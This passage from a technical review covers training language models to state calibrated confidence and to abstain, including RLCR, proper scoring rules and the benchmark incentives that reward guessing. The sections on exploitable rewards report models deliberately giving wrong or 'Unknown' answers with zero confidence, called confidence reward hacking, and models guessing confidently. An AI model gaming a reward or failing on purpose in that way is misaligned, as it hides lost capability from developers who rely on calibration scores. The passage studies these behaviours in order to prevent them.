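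The method is also inconvenient in practice, because a system has to switch between the original weights, which write answers, and the adapted weights, which score them. A user who asks the original model how sure it is will still get its untrained statement of confidence.

### How people used the numbers

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a preliminary study of whether better confidence scores change what people do. They recruited 181 people in the United States, about 20 for each version of the experiment. Each person answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and, in most versions, saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct with a confidence score. The score came from the untrained prompt, a trained estimator or a random number generator.

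People shown the trained scores agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high than when it was low. The untrained scores were too tightly clustered to help much, and people did not adjust their choices in response to random scores. Some described using a cutoff, such as distrusting any answer scored under 50%, while one relied on the model whenever they had no idea of the answer.

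Knowing better when to rely on the model did not clearly help people give better answers. Average accuracy was about the same whichever version of the scores people saw, and the people who did worst improved the most. The groups were small, and everyone learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could have worked out within a few questions that the random scores were useless. People who use a model in ordinary work seldom get such feedback, so a badly calibrated score could mislead them for much longer.

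## How can reinforcement learning reward calibrated confidence?

Supervised training on graded answers usually produces a separate estimator, or a second set of weights, to score the original model's answers. Reinforcement learning can instead train one model to answer questions and state its confidence. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores every attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns depends on the scoring formula, and under some plausible formulas it learns to give wrong answers deliberately.

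### A reward for correct answers alone

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model also states a confidence q, its expected reward is p whatever q is. A stated confidence of 100% earns as much as one of 30%, so this reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. It also favours guessing over saying "I don't know", which earns nothing.

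In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a binary reward. The model then stated a confidence of 85% to 100% on almost every question, and its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, when asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, it named the wrong person with 100% confidence.

### Subtracting the squared error

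Damani and colleagues keep the reward for correctness and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong answer earns −q². The expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

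The last term is zero only at q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward for an honest report is p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

If the model gives "Astana" a 0.7 chance of being the capital of Kazakhstan and "Almaty" 0.3, and those chances are accurate, answering "Astana" with 70% confidence earns an average reward of 0.49. Claiming 100% confidence lowers that to 0.40, and answering "Almaty" with 30% confidence earns only 0.09. Like supervised training on graded answers, the reward can also correct a confident error, because each "Almaty" answer loses q², even if the model gives that answer every time.

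RLCR does not teach a model to abstain, because even a poor guess has a positive expected reward if the model gives it low confidence. On the Jerlov Award question, the RLCR model also invented a name, but stated 25% confidence. RLCR also gives little reward for improving a poor guess. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under the usual scheme but only 0.0075 under RLCR.

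### The problem with the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also proper, so it might seem an equally good choice. The reward would then be 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest attempt earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy in nats. A model can instead give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state zero confidence. It gets no reward for correctness, but its confidence is perfect, so it loses nothing and earns ln 1 = 0. An honest attempt earns less than that whenever p is below about 0.65. At p = 0.5, it earns −0.19.

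Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough for every p.

One experiment tested whether rewarding calibration could lead a model to give wrong answers with zero confidence instead of trying to be right. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions also allowed it to answer −1, which was never correct, with zero confidence. With the logarithmic reward, the model soon gave that reply almost every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was 0. With the Brier reward, it kept predicting, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On a realistic question set, the model trained with the logarithmic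 reward did not collapse in this way. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, which uses the Brier reward.

### The main experiment

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They prompted the model to give its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. For each question, the training algorithm sampled 32 attempts and increased the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

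The training data was 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing.

A program graded the answers by exact match, so the reward trains the model to predict the chance that its answer matches the key. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the key said "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, which exact matching marks wrong.

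The comparison included several ways to obtain a confidence score from the model trained on correctness alone:

- its own stated confidence, which a prompt requested after the answer
- two classifiers, each a second 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on graded examples, one with the logarithmic score and one with the Brier score
- a linear probe on its last layer
- answer probability, the average probability of the answer's tokens

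The table shows results on ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both relevant paragraphs present, and average results across six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
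| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| … with logarithmic classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| … with Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| … with probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| … with answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

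RLCR cut the expected calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 at almost the same accuracy. Answer probability ranked the answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69, although each figure has a margin of about 0.04. It was poorly calibrated, as one would expect when a model has already settled on an answer during its reasoning. The table uses raw probabilities, and Platt scaling on graded examples might have removed much of this calibration error.

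The ranking changed when evidence was missing. On 500 held-out questions from the modified set, the AUROC of answer probability was 0.61, compared with 0.80 for RLCR and 0.77 and 0.79 for the two classifiers. A good classifier therefore came close to RLCR on the kind of data both had trained on, but it required running a second large model.

The main table does not include a confidence score based on agreement among repeated answers. For reasoning models, agreement tends to rank answers better than token probabilities do, so the experiment does not show whether RLCR beats the strongest kind of inferred confidence.

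### What carried over to other questions

On the six other datasets, RLCR had the best average AUROC and ECE. It was clearly better at ranking (AUROC of 0.68, against 0.60 for the next best methods) but only slightly better calibrated than the logarithmic classifier (ECE of 0.21 against 0.24). Its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, which is too much for anyone to take its stated confidence literally.

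The averages hide errors in both directions:

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | RLCR AUROC | Answer probability AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
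| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA must come mostly from overconfidence, since only 12% of the answers were right, while the ECE of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where 91% were right, must come mostly from underconfidence. The model's stated confidence seems to have stayed near levels that suited its training questions. It answered about 44% of a held-out sample of such questions correctly. The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it was nearly certain of everything and the questions happened to be easy for it.

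Damani and colleagues also checked whether the confidences behave like probabilities. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives its different answers should add up to at most 1. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets, so the model could still be confident in two contradictory answers.

The new reward improved calibration more than the request to analyse uncertainty did. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. A system that needs short answers can therefore omit the analysis and keep most of the improvement in calibration.

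RLCR gave weaker results elsewhere. Training on 15,000 mathematics problems with RLCR reduced the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifiers had the same ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched their ranking only after a short supervised stage on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. That stage introduced a fault in which the model, on questions outside mathematics, found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Training Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA with RLCR lowered the ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23.

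In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the same reward as RLCR, giving 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. On factual questions, their training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 70%, which they class as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

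### Which rewards a model can exploit

A model can learn to fail on purpose if doing so gives it a higher reward than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They consider rewards in which a right answer receives f(q) and a wrong answer receives g(q), where q is the stated confidence and f and g are any smooth functions, and work out when a model gets the highest reward by being both honest and accurate.

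1. Honesty requires the expected reward p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q) to be highest at q = p. Its slope there must be zero, so p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0.
2. Honesty also requires that f never falls and g never rises as q increases. More confidence must not reduce the reward for a right answer or soften the penalty for a wrong one.
3. An honest attempt earns V(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). Differentiating V and removing the terms that step 1 sets to zero gives V′(p) = f(p) − g(p).
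4. A more accurate answer therefore never pays less, as long as f is at least as large as g at every level of confidence. Because f doesn't fall and g doesn't rise, it is enough to check this as q approaches 0.

Even at the lowest confidence, a right answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. Under RLCR, the difference between the two rewards, f − g, is 2q, which is never negative. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the difference is 4q − 1, which is negative below q = 0.25. If the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, the difference is 1 + ln(q / (1 − q)), which is negative below about q = 0.27.

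The next table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at several probabilities of success. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0 under all of these rewards, so a negative entry means that failing on purpose scores higher than an honest attempt.

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
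| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

With a double Brier penalty, if a model's chance of getting a question right is below 50%, it gets a higher expected reward by failing deliberately than by trying. With a Brier penalty alone, this is true of every question the model isn't certain to get right. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward passing their test can be derived from penalties that make abstaining worthwhile below a cutoff.

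### Evidence that models exploit them

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct with each reward on four sets of questions and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which they removed two paragraphs at random, and on the medium-difficulty questions from two mathematics sets.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath | BigMath |
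|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 75.5% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 74.8% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | under 0.1% | 75.2% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | under 0.1% | 69.8% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 74.3% |

The pattern fits the theory well. The double Brier penalty reduced the model's right answers by 16% on easy HotpotQA questions and by 54% on hard ones. The logarithmic reward, which has the higher cutoff, reduced them more. On DeepMath, where the model could get only about half of even the easy questions right, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, where most questions were above the cutoffs, they reduced it much less. Training with only a Brier or logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy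 to nearly zero on all four sets. Damani and colleagues found the same collapse with a Brier penalty alone, when their model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

By the end of training under an exploitable reward, the 3-billion-parameter model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user may prefer that reply to a guess, so calling it "hacking" can make it sound worse than it is. But the model stops attempting questions that it could answer correctly 40% of the time, and reinforcement learning then cannot improve its reasoning on them. A developer who looks only at calibration would miss this problem because the score would be excellent.

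These results conflict with the earlier finding that a logarithmic reward did no serious damage on HotpotQA. The two experiments differed in model size, starting point and training algorithm, among other things. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and model size, while Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions to future work.

The last row of the table shows a simple fix. Tan and colleagues multiplied the logarithmic score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and set the minimum confidence at 1/202. Within that range, a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one, and the model's accuracy stayed close to what it reached with the correctness reward.

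### Rewards that lean towards caution or boldness

Many different rewards pass the test, and all of them make q = p the best report. They differ in how much they penalise a model that misses it. With RLCR, the expected loss is (q − p)², the same in both directions. Tan and colleagues also study rewards with unequal losses. One of them, the Brier-log hybrid, pays

f(q) = q for a right answer, and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one

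The next table shows the expected loss when the true chance of success is 0.7 and the model's stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high or too low. The second row is for a reward from a family designed to tolerate overconfidence.

| Reward | Loss at q = 0.9 | Loss at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

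These differences matter only because real models misjudge their chance of success, and the reward determines whether overestimating or underestimating it is penalised more. In experiments with models from the Qwen and Gemma families, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models, and the correctness reward produced the most overconfident ones. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format, and this distorted the accuracy figures.

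A reward that passes the test can still reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 33% of the easy questions right after training with the Brier-log hybrid, compared with 53% after training with the correctness reward. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives very little reward for an uncertain success. An attempt with a 40% chance of being correct, and honestly stated confidence, receives 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under the correctness reward. The test guarantees only that a better answer receives a higher reward, and a small difference may be too weak a signal to learn from.

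### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR would still reward high confidence in it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers, its confidence q in the answer and its confidence r that the reasoning is sound. They start from RLCR's reward and subtract a further penalty:

λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right, and λ₂r² if it is wrong

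The reward encourages the two numbers to agree when the answer is right and adds a penalty for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The models were trained on mathematics and tested on six sets of mathematics questions and six sets of other questions. The separate estimator in the table is a model trained to predict whether another model, which was trained only for correctness, answers correctly.

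| Model | Method | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other questions: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separate estimator | 56.9% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 47.6% | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Separate estimator | 66.6% | 0.83 | 0.20 | 47.2% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
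| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR in all four comparisons and slightly more accurate. It improved ranking less consistently. On other questions, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ranked answers barely better than chance with either reward. On mathematics, the separate estimator ranked answers much better than RL-ARC or RLCR.

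The improvement may have less to do with reasoning than the design suggests. Nobody grades the reasoning in this scheme, so r is rewarded only according to whether the final answer is right. The extra penalty also means that the reward is no longer proper. With λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 1 for illustration, the best choice of r is p·q, and the expected penalty is then p(1 − p)q². The best answer confidence becomes

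q = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

which is 0.58 when the true chance is 0.7. For any positive λ₁ and λ₂, the best q is below p unless the outcome is certain. A model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions would benefit from any such downward push, whether or not it had learned to judge its own reasoning.

Guo and colleagues use a different signal, a written marker that the model can insert in the middle of its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. The reward depends on both the marker and the final answer:

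| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the marker does not change the chance p of being right, an unmarked attempt earns 7p − 2 on average and a marked one earns 3.5p. Marking therefore earns more when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. This makes the marker a coarse, two-level confidence score, but the model writes it while it can still look something up. A model can't gain by failing deliberately, because a marked wrong answer earns 0 and a marked attempt with any chance of success earns more on average.

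After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions, so about four in ten wrong answers still had no marker. Average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of that gain may come from formatting, because the grading program looked for the answer on a line at the end of the response, and the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

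## How are models trained to say "I don't know"?

A model that either answers or says "I don't know" gives its user one bit of information about its confidence, which is whether it is above or below a cutoff. If the model answers only when its confidence is above 75%, the user can't tell an answer given at 76% confidence from one given at 99%, or a refusal at 74% from complete ignorance. Whether the model answers also depends on both what it knows and how cautious it is, so a model that abstains on 30% of questions may know little or may have a high cutoff.

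The right cutoff depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They note that OpenAI's specification for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any cutoff strictly between 0 and 1 fits that ranking.

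Partial knowledge can make it harder for a model to decide when to abstain. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in the language, but a model that knows some Māori has to estimate how likely it is to answer each question correctly.

### Admissions of ignorance in the training text

Kalai and colleagues prove that the lower bound on falsehoods, set by the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, holds even if the pretraining text contains no errors and many admissions of ignorance. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is only slightly higher, so the bound is nearly tight.

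Admissions of ignorance in training text show what the writers didn't know. A base model can learn from them how often people say they don't know a birthday, but not which birthdays are missing from its own training data. Developers therefore have to teach the model to say "I don't know" in post-training, using information about what that model gets wrong.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced an early method, R-Tuning, in 2023. They asked the model training questions and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on examples that ended with a statement of certainty if the model had answered correctly and a statement of uncertainty if it had not. In a simpler version, the training answer is "I don't know" for every question the model got wrong.

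Teaching a model the right answers, even when they are available, has its own risk compared with teaching it to say "I don't know". A 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which Kalai and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning on new facts can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later.

Fine-tuning on refusals also has an implicit cutoff. Suppose a model gets 40% of a group of similar questions right and can't tell which ones. About 60% of its training examples for the group then contain a refusal, and cross-entropy trains it to refuse with a probability of 0.6. If the model always gives its most likely reply, it refuses the whole group, so the effective cutoff is 0.5. If it samples at temperature 1, it refuses a random 60% of the questions, including many that it would have answered correctly. Changing the cutoff requires relabelling the data and training again. The labels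 also describe the model before fine-tuning, so they become less accurate as training changes it.

Other researchers train models on preferences between replies. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), cited by Tan and colleagues, used this kind of training to discourage a model from presenting claims as fact when it was unsure, and found that the model also abstained more.

### Rewards with three levels

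Reinforcement learning lets a developer choose the cutoff directly. If a right answer earns a, an abstention b and a wrong answer d, then answering with a chance p of being right pays more than abstaining when

p > (b − d) / (a − d)

| Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
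| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

The first row is the ordinary reward for correctness, under which abstaining never scores better than guessing. The second is the reward in TruthRL, a method that Wei, Yang and colleagues published in 2025. Some evaluations use the same three values. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 for a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, scores models in the same way. A penalty equal to the reward suits only users who want any answer with a better than even chance of being right. Someone asking about an elevator's weight limit needs more certainty than that, while someone brainstorming can accept less.

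A model that abstains whenever its chance of being correct is below 50% stops practicing on the questions where it most needs to improve. Confidence rewards that encourage a model to fail on purpose have the same drawback.

### Stating the penalty

The cutoff doesn't have to be fixed during training. Kalai and colleagues propose writing it into each question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with a chance p of being right is

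p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which would put the cutoff at two thirds. The 2026 article has the correct figure.)

Suppose a model gives "Astana" an accurate 0.7 chance of being the capital of Kazakhstan. On average, answering earns 0.4 points when t = 0.5, but loses 0.2 when t = 0.75 and 2 when t = 0.9. The model should therefore name the city in the first case and abstain in the other two.

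An equivalent scheme gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it easier to explain. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, guessing is worthwhile only when the guess has a better than 75% chance of being right. Several standardised exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar rules.

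Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it abstains when it should at every stated cutoff. An auditor can check this by running the same test at several cutoffs and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Together, the replies also give a range for the model's confidence. If a model names Astana at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.75, its confidence lies between the two, and more cutoffs would narrow the range.

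### From many cutoffs to one probability

A model that states its confidence has in effect answered the question at every cutoff at once. Suppose that it gives an answer with confidence c. A program then picks a cutoff t at random. If t is below c, the program counts the answer and applies the penalty rule. If t is above c, it treats the model as having abstained and awards 0. Let w(t) be the weight given to each cutoff. The average reward for a right answer is

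f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

and for a wrong one

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the factor 1 − t cancels in the second integral, and the results are

f(c) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)², and g(c) = −c²

This is the RLCR reward, correctness minus the Brier score.

The derivation also explains why honesty pays. A model that states a confidence c above its true chance p has its answer counted at the cutoffs between p and c, where each answer loses (t − p)/(1 − t) on average. The total loss is

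∫ₚᶜ 2(1 − t) · (t − p)/(1 − t) dt = (c − p)²

A model that states too low a confidence fails to answer at some cutoffs where answering would have raised its expected score, and it loses as much as a model that is overconfident by the same margin. The squared error in RLCR therefore measures how much score a model loses by answering, or failing to answer, at the wrong cutoffs.

Choosing a confidence reward therefore means assuming how cautious users are. RLCR puts half of its weight on cutoffs below 0.29, so it mostly represents users who tolerate mistakes. Weighting all cutoffs equally gives f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), the Brier-log hybrid, which penalises overconfidence much more than RLCR does. The ordinary correctness reward is the extreme case, with all its weight at t = 0.

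Tan and colleagues credit the averaging idea to two other groups, whose papers' current versions date from 2026. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues built rewards from the penalty rule and kept the stated confidence away from 0 and 1, where a logarithmic penalty becomes extreme. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues built a family of such rewards and proved them proper.

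When Tan and colleagues experimented with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the choice of weights mattered mainly on questions that were hard for the model. On medium-difficulty questions from BigMath, seven rewards with different weights all gave accuracies between 74.4% and 75.7%. On the harder DeepMath, accuracy was 38.0% with RLCR, 36.1% with a reward that put more weight on high cutoffs, and 22.6% with equal weights.

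### What benchmarks reward

Models still guess even though abstention is easy to reward, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare them. Most benchmarks report accuracy, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point if it guesses "September 10" and no chance if it abstains. The paper's formal argument holds for any beliefs a model might have about the answer, since some answer always has a chance above zero of being correct. It also applies to models that can search the web, because a search may find nothing.

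Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" may score lower (3 or 4) than a fair reply containing factual errors (5 or 6). Language-model graders also sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards guessing over abstaining.

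Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that is always wrong but reports 0% confidence has zero calibration error. They would often prefer the model to withhold such answers, because some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

Their main example compares two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures from 2025, and the others come from a later run for the 2026 article. In the last two rows, the prompt told the models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess.

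| Instructions | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule (2025) | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| No scoring rule (later run) | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt states no rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes about three times as many errors. In the later run, a penalty of 0.08 points per wrong answer would have tied the two models, and any larger penalty would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

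The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini was good at picking which questions to refuse. Without a scoring rule, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered a further 61.7% of all questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously refused. But without a scoring rule it was right on less than half of the questions it answered, so it should have refused more often for a user with a cutoff of 0.5.

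This comparison shows that accuracy can rank models in an order few users would choose, but not that benchmarks cause models to hallucinate. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini when leaderboards already rewarded guessing, and evidently accepted a lower score for a model that abstained far more often. Pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards and poor confidence estimates could all produce guessing even if leaderboards didn't reward it.

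### Frontier models and the price of refusing

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four larger models, with and without a method for reducing errors. The method was sampling agreement with two samples and a strict cutoff. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, a program kept the first answer, and otherwise the model abstained.

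The next table shows the results when the prompt stated no scoring rule. The error and abstention rates are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by a point. The last column shows the scores for the same answers with a penalty of 3, under which a model that always abstained would get 0.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty 3 |
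|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Single answer | 71% | 28% | 1% | −0.1 |
| | Consistency check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Single answer | 49% | 44% | 7% | −0.8 |
| | Consistency check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | Single answer | 49% | 47% | 4% | −0.9 |
| | Consistency check | 36% | 15% | 49% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Single answer | 37% | 30% | 33% | −0.5 |
| | Consistency check | 34% | 20% | 46% | −0.3 |

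By default, three of the four models almost never abstained. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer a third of the questions, and its error rate was close to that of Gemini 3 Pro, which answered far more questions correctly. Error rates alone would make the two look equally good, and accuracy wouldn't show that Claude often abstained instead of guessing.

The consistency check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but every model also lost right answers. Gemini lost one right answer for about every two errors it avoided, Grok one for 2.5, Claude one for about three and GPT-5 one for about four. Refusing questions at random would have avoided less than one error for each right answer lost, so the check detects errors better than chance. The lost answers still matter to a user who would rather have a doubtful answer than none. For Gemini, the check is worthwhile only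 if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Like any measure of agreement, the check also misses confident errors. Among the answers that passed, 13% of Gemini's were wrong, as were 25% of GPT-5's, 29% of Grok's and 37% of Claude's.

Even without the check, refusing lowered Claude's accuracy, which rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. It had been withholding about a fifth of the right answers it could give. Claude had refused 33% of the questions, so at least about a quarter of its refusals seem to have withheld a right answer, compared with 9% for GPT-5-mini. Whether Claude refused too often depends on how likely an answer must be to be right before the user wants it. Refusing these questions was a mistake if the user wants any answer with at least a 20% chance of being right, but correct if the user wants at least 75%.

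Telling the models how they would be scored helped somewhat. The next table shows each model's score with a penalty of 1, first with a prompt that didn't mention scoring and then with one stating that abstaining would earn half credit.

| Model | Single answer, rule unstated | Single answer, rule stated | Consistency check, rule unstated | Consistency check, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
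| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

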